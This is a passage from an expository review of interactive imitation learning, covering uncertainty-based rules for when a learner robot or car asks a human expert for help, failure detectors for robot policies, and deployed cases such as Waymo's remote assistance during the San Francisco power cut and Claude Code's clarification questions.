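Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the weight is 1 when the uncertainty U is 0 and approaches 0 as U grows. The probability that the expert acts is the expert's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For the learner, U is 30 times the variance across 16 dropout runs. For the expert, Diaz Cabrera sets U to 0 when the expert gives any input and to infinity otherwise, and assumes that the expert is always attentive.

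With these choices, the expert's weight is zero when the expert gives no input, so the learner acts with probability 1 at any finite level of uncertainty. The mixing rule therefore never triggers a request to the expert. The learner's uncertainty affects control only after a person has noticed a problem and intervened, which makes the scheme human-gated in practice.

The expert's intervention may not take effect immediately. The expert gets control with a probability of 99.5 per cent if the learner's variance is 0.1, 59 per cent if it is 0.01, and 50 per cent if the learner is completely confident. Taken literally, the rule blocks about half of the expert's corrections when the learner is confident, although confident mistakes most need correcting.

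Diaz Cabrera tested UPMS on lane following in a simulator based on Duckietown, a model town for self-driving research. Training lasted ten episodes of about 512 steps each, with a human expert in control throughout the first. Diaz Cabrera repeated the training three times. Driving in the opposite lane or in the wrong direction incurs a penalty. AggreVaTe is related to DAgger but also tries exploratory actions.

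| Method | Reward | Penalties | Times off the map | Queries or interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert drives throughout | 3,435 | 9 | 2 | 5,120 |
| DAgger | 3,176 | 33 | 1 | 2,924 |
| AggreVaTe | 3,155 | 253 | 13 | 4,440 |
| DropoutDAgger | 3,575 | 18 | 5 | 2,826 |
| UPMS | 3,807 | 10 | 1 | 994 |
| UPMS, no exploration, learns from its own actions | 3,948 | 4 | 0 | 1,100 |

UPMS earned more reward than the other methods while making about a third as many queries as DropoutDAgger, and its best variant never left the map. But the counts of such events are small. If two methods were equally likely to cause each of six events, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The human expert left the map twice, so a guarantee bounded by that expert's safety would still allow some accidents.

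The last column also counts different kinds of work. Diaz Cabrera's version of DropoutDAgger asked for help when its variance exceeded 0.1, whereas the person supervising UPMS decided when to intervene. The 994 doesn't include the effort of watching the other 4,100 or so steps. Diaz Cabrera objects to schemes driven by the expert's uncertainty because any guarantee they offer depends on the expert's attention, but this objection also applies to his own scheme.

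### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Networks with the same architecture and training data may make the same mistakes despite different starting weights, and they usually share sensors too. If a camera system places the centre of the lane 30 centimetres too far to the right, every network receives the same wrong position. They will probably all steer towards the wrong line with hardly any spread, so the doubt rule will allow the action.

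Even without a faulty sensor, the spread may be too small. Menda and colleagues chose ensembles over dropout for EnsembleDAgger partly because of a test in which the networks learned a simple curve from eight points. They compared each method's spread with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. The ensembles' spread matched it most closely, but they had rescaled each method's spread to the same total to make the comparison easier. The test therefore checks where the spread is largest but not whether it is large enough, since an ensemble that underestimated its error tenfold everywhere would have matched just as well.

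Much can depend on giving the networks different information. In an experiment in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) hid a random selection of sensor readings from each network before training, so if one sensor fails, the networks that never used it are unaffected. The method then works without an expert.

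1. Each network predicts an action and a variance.
2. The system combines the predictions and gives more weight to those with a low variance.
3. Each network takes a small training step towards the combined action, at every step of the run.

Lemmel and colleagues shifted one joint-angle reading of a simulated four-legged robot by 0.1, and the robot could no longer walk. Ensembles in which each network received about 50 or 70 per cent of the readings recovered close to their original performance over 100 episodes of self-training, but withholding readings was not enough without the self-training. An ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not recover, even with self-training. When a different sensor failed, recovery was only partial.

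The method relies on networks affected by a fault reporting a high variance. Lemmel and colleagues assume this, and the recovery they observed is consistent with it. If a faulty reading left some networks wrong but reporting a low variance, they would dominate the combined action, and the other networks would learn the mistake. Simultaneous faults also leave fewer networks unaffected. If each of five networks receives any given sensor's readings with probability one half, the chance that at least one network avoids a single faulty sensor is 97 per cent. With three faulty sensors, the chance that at least one network avoids them all is only 49 per cent. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested simultaneous faults or a physical robot, and a car that loses control when a sensor shifts would not have 100 episodes in which to recover.

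### Counting runs without failure

One crash in simulation can disprove a safety claim, but successful runs provide much weaker evidence. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with n successes at 95 per cent confidence, which is close to 3/n for more than about 20 runs.

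| Runs without failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SafeDAgger's final policy drove six test runs, one with traffic and one without on each of three tracks. The doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions on the pendulum, but that result is still consistent with a failure in almost one training run in ten. To show that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, an engineer needs 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

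The formula applies to one fixed policy, but an interactive learner's policy changes after every round, so runs of an earlier policy can't count towards the total for the latest one. Tuning also adds bias. Menda and colleagues chose the thresholds for DropoutDAgger by trying many combinations, and the one that does best in such a search probably does so partly by luck. The result also covers only the situations that the simulator generates, so 299 perfect runs on dry roads aren't evidence of how the car handles ice.

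Simulated experts also make the query rules look easier to use than they are. In the SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger experiments, the experts were programs that answered each query within the same time step, no matter how many there were. When Kobayashi instead had a person control a four-legged robot that scoops up balls, the robot hit walls because the person couldn't react in time to EnsembleDAgger's sudden handovers. Kobayashi abandoned that method after one trial, but completed three 30-minute trials with CubeDAgger. The resulting policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

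## Experiments with physical robots and human experts

Unlike the programs that served as experts in most of the simulations, a person needs time to notice a problem and act, and a car or robot arm may keep moving in the meantime. Most trials with people have used slow tasks, or robots that wait for an answer, so they show more about who should decide when the person steps in than about what happens when the person responds late.

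### A driver who takes over at will

DAgger is awkward for a human expert steering a car because the car carries out the expert's commands only at random moments, or never. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer well only when they can feel the vehicle respond. Drivers who feel they have lost some control tend to overcorrect, much as a pilot can make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

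In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), only one of the two is in control at any time.

1. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state.
2. The expert takes control by turning the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control to the learner.
3. The system records labels only while the expert is in control, and the learner retrains after each round.
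4. At every takeover, the system also logs the learner's doubt, measured by the spread of an ensemble as in EnsembleDAgger.

After training, the average of the last quarter of these doubt values becomes a safety threshold. When doubt exceeds it, a more cautious controller could take over.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car with a safety driver on board. The car had to weave between simulated stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a simulated road. The learner received exact measurements of its position and surroundings instead of camera images. On five arrangements of obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. The reported rates imply that each policy drove about a kilometre. With no collisions over that distance, HG-DAgger's true collision rate could still be as high as three per kilometre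 at 95 per cent confidence, so the trial doesn't show that it is safer than DAgger.

In a larger test of the threshold, run in simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above. It also left the road 20 times less often when it started below. This supports the assumption that unfamiliar states tend to be the dangerous ones, at least on this road, but 0.6 collisions per kilometre is still far from safe.

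Using the threshold to call a person would count the human reaction delay twice. Suppose doubt rises by 0.1 every half second as the car drifts towards an obstacle. The driver notices the problem when doubt is 0.3 and turns the wheel a second later, so the log records 0.5. An alarm set at 0.5 would sound when an attentive driver would already have taken control, and the person would only then begin to react. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the threshold to switch to an automatic controller, which would avoid the second delay.

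### Calling for help on a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot call for help so that the person doesn't have to watch all the time. The person chooses the rate of calls in advance. The robot calls if its situation is novel, as measured by the spread of five networks' outputs, or if it is risky. The risk test is meant for situations that are familiar but dangerous, like the mountain road where the doubt rule fails. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves a fork close to a person's mouth, where a small error matters however often the robot has practised.

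Risk is defined as

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task after taking action a in state s, with a small discount for slow completion. This measures the risk of failing the task, which differs from the risk of harm. A robot that is about to finish its job by knocking over a cup has a low risk score.

With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot sets each threshold at the value that 1 per cent of its past states exceeded. The budget therefore limits the number of calls regardless of how common danger is. If 10 per cent of states are dangerous, a 1 per cent threshold flags at most a tenth of the dangerous ones.

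In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder, with help from a person at a keyboard. All the methods in the table started from the same 30 demonstrations.

| Method | Success alone, after training | Success with help, after training | Success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 37 of 67 |
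| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 83 of 83 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 76 of 86 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced the learner's success without human help to 49 of 100 attempts. ThriftyDAgger also required more than twice as many human actions per successful training run as HG-DAgger, because the robot was slow to take back control.

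Hoque and colleagues then trained a da Vinci surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using camera images and 25 demonstrations. Without human help, the cloned policy failed all 15 attempts, while HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 10 of 15 and ThriftyDAgger's in 12. With human help available, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15, which is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent. A hand-written rule changed any movement that would have brought the arm within a centimetre of a peg's centre, so the query rule didn't have to prevent collisions with the pegs.

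In training, 21 of ThriftyDAgger's 227 runs failed across the ring task, the cable task and a third task of stacking blocks, compared with one of 228 for HG-DAgger, which relies on a person to watch the robot. The failures did no damage, but the difference suggests that a robot-gated learner misses some problems that an attentive person would catch.

### Ten people and three robots

That advantage disappeared when people had to watch several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten participants, aged 18 to 37, to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Each participant tried all four methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime announced that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots.

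| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found | Time spent operating a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 365 s |

Participants also reported less frustration and mental demand with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Some found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger's frequent calls interrupted their game.

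Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants supervising three robots spent nearly 60 per cent of a session of about ten minutes operating one of them. If two robots requested help at once, one had to wait, and each robot stood idle for about 7 per cent of the time steps on average. The theorems of Cohen and colleagues assume an expert who is available at every step, but one person can't always be available to three robots. The only harm from waiting in this experiment was that fewer tasks were completed, because a waiting robot stayed still and nothing around it moved.

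### A plan the teacher can check

When a robot hands over control, it usually discards the action it was about to take, so nobody finds out whether that action would have been right. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the learner instead shows the teacher its plan, which in the experiments is an image marked with where to pick something up and where to put it down. The teacher can respond in three ways.

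- **Validation.** The plan is right, so the robot carries it out and adds it to the training data.
- **Annotation.** The plan is wrong, so the teacher marks the right places.
- **Relabelling.** The plan is wrong for this command but right for another one. If the robot was told to fetch the red bolt and planned to fetch the green one, the teacher can save the plan as an example of fetching the green bolt, then annotate the right plan.

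The answers also help the learner decide when to ask. An engineer can choose a target sensitivity, which is the share of wrong plans that lead to a query, and the system adjusts its uncertainty threshold to meet that target. ASkDAgger also asks at random, as ConformalDAgger does, to get labels for confident mistakes. It fits a curve that estimates how often unchecked plans are wrong at each level of uncertainty. In a test on handwritten digits with a target of 90 per cent, it achieved a sensitivity of 89.9 per cent with the estimates for unchecked cases and only 62.8 per cent without them.

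With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the robot still carries out one in ten wrong plans without querying the teacher. If 30 per cent of the learner's plans are wrong, that amounts to 3 per cent of all plans. The system can instead target an overall success rate, but that calculation assumes that the teacher is always right.

In the physical trial, Luijkx and colleagues had a robot arm insert coloured bolts into a 3D-printed engine block, following commands to, for example, put the red bolt in hole 4. They collected 150 demonstrations. The system's success rate stayed high while the learner was still improving, and most of the later demonstrations were validations. They also had a four-legged Spot robot sort rubbish into two bins as a demonstration, with no comparison.

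In a 45-minute recording of the engine task, validation took 3.7 seconds on average, relabelling 7.5 and annotation 7.0. The robot needed about 25 seconds to carry out each action, and observing and resetting the scene took further time. A complete cycle therefore lasted about 37 seconds with validation and 40 with annotation, so validating a plan instead of annotating one saved only about 8 per cent of the time. The saving in mental effort may be larger, but Luijkx and colleagues did not run a study with participants, though they call for one.

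The work also does not show how accurately people judge the plans. In the larger simulated experiments, a program checked each plan by trying it out and then restoring the scene, which no human teacher can do. A person who has confirmed fifty good plans in a row might confirm a bad one without looking closely. The robot would then carry out the bad plan and learn from it as a correct example. If the system were targeting a success rate, the false confirmation would also make the learner look more reliable, so the system would query the person less often.

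### Alarms for large robot policies

Researchers have recently turned to policies that are too large or too general for the older query rules. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), for example, take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *SAFE* reports that they succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones. Running an ensemble of such models takes a lot of computation, so researchers add a small failure detector to a single model.

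*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, an alarm that learns only from successful runs. Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn ordinary observations into random noise of a known size. An unusual observation produces noise that is too large, which raises the score. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold for each moment of the task so that at most 5 per cent of successful runs should cross the threshold at any point. As with any novelty detector calibrated this way, the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures.

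Xu and colleagues tested nine signals in four simulated tasks, and in some of these the camera moved 10 centimetres partway through. They also tested the signals on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures. The best signal in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent in the robot tasks. A balanced accuracy of 76 per cent could mean detecting 57 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. An engineer who had to choose one signal in advance would do somewhat worse on average.

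False alarms increased sharply when conditions changed on the physical robots. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most signals performed worse when the towel was crumpled or had a new colour, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. The guarantee no longer applied because these runs did not resemble the calibration runs. Calibrating again in the new conditions helped, but it required collecting successful runs there first. In five of the eight robot settings, only 12 to 18 runs determined the width of the safe range, fewer than the 19 that a 5 per cent limit requires.

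*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from a VLA's internal features, which tend to move into the same region when the model is failing, whatever the task. A network with one or two layers learns to recognise this from both successful and failed runs, so *SAFE*, unlike FAIL-Detect, needs failure data.

In the simulated tests, some tasks were held back from training. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The simpler version of *SAFE* averaged 78 per cent on the new tasks, compared with about 74 for the best alternative and 54 to 62 for the model's confidence in its own outputs. ROC-AUC measures how well the score ranks runs, but the detection and false-alarm rates also depend on the threshold. *SAFE* sets the threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, so its limit on false alarms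 is not guaranteed to hold for new ones.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the alarm gives a person time to prevent the failure. Xu and colleagues measure the time from the start of the run to the alarm, and their better signals usually triggered it before a successful run would have ended. In their examples, however, the alarm came when a part slipped from the gripper, both arms dropped a hammer, or a fold failed. In *SAFE*'s example of a robot dropping a pot, the features enter the failure region as the robot begins to fail. An alarm at that moment is useful if the robot can pick the object up again, but an alarm at the moment a car hits something is too late to prevent the collision.

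The computation can also take too long. At every step, a rival method, STAC, checks whether 256 candidate plans agree with the previous ones. In Xu and colleagues' test, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step and STAC took 1.45, long enough for a car at 20 metres per second to travel 29 metres.

### Sixty metres in three seconds

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second sounds an alarm for its driver to take over, and the driver takes 3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control. The car covers 60 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The alarm must therefore sound at least 85 metres before a stationary obstacle. If the car starts braking by itself when the alarm sounds, 25 metres is enough.

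At this speed, a query can prevent the collision only if the learner recognises the danger more than four seconds ahead or the car can stop safely without the driver. On packed snow, where the car may brake at only 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes 100 metres, or 160 metres including the driver's delay. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing.

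The three seconds are an assumption, because none of the three trials measured how long a person needs to regain control of a moving vehicle. Kelly and colleagues logged doubt at each takeover, but not the time since the danger appeared. In Hoque and colleagues' ring simulation, the robot waited until the person pressed a key. The closest figure is the average of 3.7 seconds that Luijkx and colleagues recorded for validating a plan, but that is a different task, and the person was already working with the robot. The standard deviation was 1.9 seconds, so an answer two standard deviations slower than average would take 7.5 seconds. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel 150 metres in that time. A safety case has to allow for such slow answers, since the average is a poor guide to the slowest ones.

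At five decisions a second, a 3-second delay lasts 15 steps, but the theorems of Cohen and colleagues allow the expert only one. Ross and colleagues' measure of recoverability, u, also assumes that the expert takes over immediately after a single wrong action. If the learner or nobody is steering for the next 15 steps, a mistake that an immediate correction would have made harmless can become fatal. The physical trials avoided this problem by using slow tasks or by having the robot stop while it waited, as the whiteboard robot did in the ConformalDAgger trial.

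### Labels from someone who is not in control

Human delay also affects what the learner learns. Hoque and colleagues paused the ring simulation until the person pressed a key, partly to avoid recording "do nothing" as the expert's answer while the person was still reacting. If a system kept running and recorded the controls during a 3-second takeover, it would record 15 "do nothing" labels from the moments when the right action mattered most.

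HG-DAgger avoids these labels by recording data only once the expert has control. The training data therefore includes recoveries, but no labels for the seconds in which the trouble developed.

Kelly and colleagues may have observed the effect of poor labels in their simulation. DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner controlled the car more of the time. The researchers attribute this to a lag the driver felt between turning the wheel and seeing the car respond, which made the driver steer worse. They did not measure label quality separately, and the new states the learner reached could also have caused the instability. A direct test would have the same person label the same situations with and without control of the car.

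Ross and colleagues' analysis of DAgger treats a label as the expert's action in the labeled state, regardless of who is driving. Some of the later theorems allow noisy labels. Collecting more labels can average out independent errors, but not a habit such as always braking half a second late. The learner would copy the habit, and its uncertainty might fall because the labels agree.

### When calls become rare

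The theorems that guarantee a vanishing query rate also assume that the expert's answers don't get worse over time. The experiments with people don't test this assumption. In the three-robot study, ThriftyDAgger requested help about once every 80 seconds in a ten-minute session, so the participants had little chance to lose concentration.

False alarms could also weaken the person's response. If a detector catches 57 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs, and one run in 100 fails, then 10,000 runs produce 57 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in ten would be real, so the person would have good reason to expect the next one to be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

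Random queries such as ASkDAgger's might help keep the person attentive, since they would have to answer regularly even if the learner rarely needed help. Luijkx and colleagues use these queries only to estimate the learner's errors. Whether they also improve the person's response to a real emergency has yet to be tested.

### Experts who disagree

The theorems assume a single expert with a fixed policy, but a system that runs all day needs several people. If two teachers disagree about one plan in twenty, a learner that copies the first perfectly will appear to be wrong 5 per cent of the time when the second is on duty. If the data contain both teachers' answers, the learner may settle on a compromise that neither would accept. More queries won't resolve the disagreement unless the learner knows who is answering or someone decides which answer is right.

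These trials did not test how changing the expert affects the results, and Luijkx and colleagues list teachers who differ or make mistakes as future work. Whether a run succeeded can also be disputed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, robots in unfamiliar conditions sometimes completed the task slowly and jerkily, and the alarm flagged these runs. Xu and colleagues counted these alarms as false but suggested that such runs should perhaps count as failures.

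## Deployed systems that ask people for help

No participant in the trials above supervised more than three robots at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 70 people on duty to answer questions from about 3,000 cars. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its users questions during ordinary work. Neither system is a pure imitation learner, and none of the theorems' guarantees apply to them. They still show what happens when asking for help becomes routine, including some failures that can't occur in a trial with one attentive expert.

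Deployed systems don't show how much safety comes from asking people for help. Waymo reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The company's figure compares the whole service with human drivers, and nobody has published a comparison between cars that can ask for help and cars that can't.

### What a driverless taxi asks

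The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a letter in which Waymo describes its remote assistance. Nobody watches the cars continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents. A free agent with the right training answers, then returns to the pool. The scheme is therefore robot-gated, although the car may also request an extra check when it could confidently proceed. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others are requests for a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

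Waymo's agents supply a fact or suggest a path but don't steer, and the car's software decides whether to use their input. Waymo has built one tool that comes closer to remote driving. It prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman objects that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a human performs part of it. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

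Waymo has 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo treats the true ratio as confidential. All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo's public figures give only a loose upper limit on that rate. Its cars drive four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles per agent on duty each hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most about one question for every three miles of driving.

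Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves. But the company is also expanding into unfamiliar places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities and that they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

The letter also makes clear that the car must avoid collisions by itself and that its questions aren't meant to prevent them. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Because people take time to answer, asking can help only when the car has time to wait.

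### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars can usually keep driving while a question is open, but Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that a car asking for this confirmation waits for the answer.

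The first traffic signals failed around noon, and Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests for help rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and that, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't leave without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops happened away from dark signals, because of traffic or other drivers. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and someone had to retrieve the car after the rest. Several accounts of the event confuse stops with cars and mention 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

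Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the same day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of these signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The service as a whole failed despite a high success rate at individual junctions.

Waymo has not published how long cars waited for an answer. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo's representatives also declined to say at a hearing in March 2026 how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The authority's summary lists three Waymo cars that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. In most of the robot trials, an idle robot did no harm, but a car that stops at a junction may endanger someone waiting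 for an ambulance even if its own passenger is safe.

Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) contrasts this with a California law that required such lines, by July 2026, to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

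Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car did roughly what its designers intended: stop and request help when uncertain. The problem arose because hundreds of cars did this in the same part of one city.

### Why rare questions can arrive together

Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can then answer 40 questions a minute.

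On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for help every two hours. Together, the cars send about seven requests a minute, which keeps three or four agents busy. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 20 agents are busy at a given moment is less than one in a hundred million.

Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the cars would ask about 80 questions a minute, twice what the agents can answer. A queue forms and grows until enough cars are standing still that the rest ask only 40 questions a minute. With W as the time from question to answer,

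800/(10 + W) = 40,

so W is 10 minutes. Each car then waits as long as it drives, and about 400 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment. If the agents also serve other cities, cars there have to wait as well.

The average rate of questions barely changes when a power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. A car that drives 12 hours a day asks about 2,190 questions a year, and an hour-long power cut adds three. A proof that one learner's query rate vanishes over time doesn't rule out such an hour, because it doesn't limit how many learners ask at once. New software faults, snowstorms and large public events could have the same effect, since each confuses many cars at once.

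In the example, doubling the number of agents or halving the number of questions would remove most of the delay. Waymo has worked on both. It told the city's supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It now gets an internal alert when questions about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it would otherwise have to ask for. Because the questions share a cause, this one piece of information can replace hundreds of separate answers.

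However, the region marker also removes a check by a human agent. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and some of them may have stopped a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment. Waymo doesn't disclose how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, so outsiders can't tell how much protection is lost when cars request fewer confirmations.

Another possible remedy is to put fewer cars on the road when the agents are overloaded. Zoox, a competitor, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Cars that have already stopped are harder to help because they can block one another. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society suggests that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote agents treat each car as a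 separate case. Agents who take requests in the order they arrive might answer a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still waiting for help.

### A school bus and a wrong answer

A fast answer may still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must wait for such a bus. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which may still change.

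1. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.
2. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. The learner did well here, since the car stopped, identified the information it needed and sent a clear question. It then passed the bus illegally because of the expert's answer. Every guarantee in the earlier sections treats the expert as the standard, so by that measure the car made no mistake. Copying the surrounding traffic would have led to the same result, because five human drivers also passed the bus.

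Waymo and the other companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. When it asks a question because it can't settle the matter itself, it is much less able to reject the answer. The safest course may then be to treat a "No" as one more piece of evidence and stay put while the stop arm still looks extended.

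A second agent's opinion might catch an occasional slip. If each agent were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question once in a million. But a poor image could mislead both, and in the queue example a second opinion on every question would double the agents' work. Waymo says in its letter that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time and decertifies them for mistakes until they retrain, but the letter gives no error rate.

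Waymo cars have passed stopped school buses on other occasions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an investigation that the road safety regulator opened in October 2025 after a media report about a car in Atlanta. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing the street. In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars. NHTSA has therefore opened a second inquiry, into whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

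The recall describes a defect in which a car may slow down or stop for the bus and then pass it. This is consistent with a car asking for help and receiving a wrong answer, as on 12 January, or with a car reversing its own decision without asking. The public accounts establish a question and a wrong answer only for 12 January. They don't establish that any of the cars failed to ask, so the other incidents can't be counted for or against the query rule. To distinguish between the two explanations, investigators would need each car's log of questions and answers, which Waymo says it keeps.

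### Counting a coding agent's questions

Claude Code writes and runs software for a user who may not be watching. It can stop to ask a question (robot-gated), and the user can interrupt it (human-gated). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often each happened in about 500,000 sessions, as part of a study of use in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

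The reasons differed as well.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
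| To request missing access or credentials | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the last of the agent's reasons resembles the safety checks in earlier sections. Most of the others concern what the user wants or what the agent needs to continue. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups, and researchers could not check the underlying conversations by hand because of the study's privacy rules.

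Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in when needed, but acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

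These counts don't show whether the agent asked when it mattered. If 100 of 1,000 tasks contain a decision the agent should not make alone, and the agent asks a question in 200 tasks, those 200 could include all of the 100 or none of them. The increase in questions with task complexity is also hard to interpret. If a complex task involves ten times as many decisions as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often per task asks only a fifth as often per decision.

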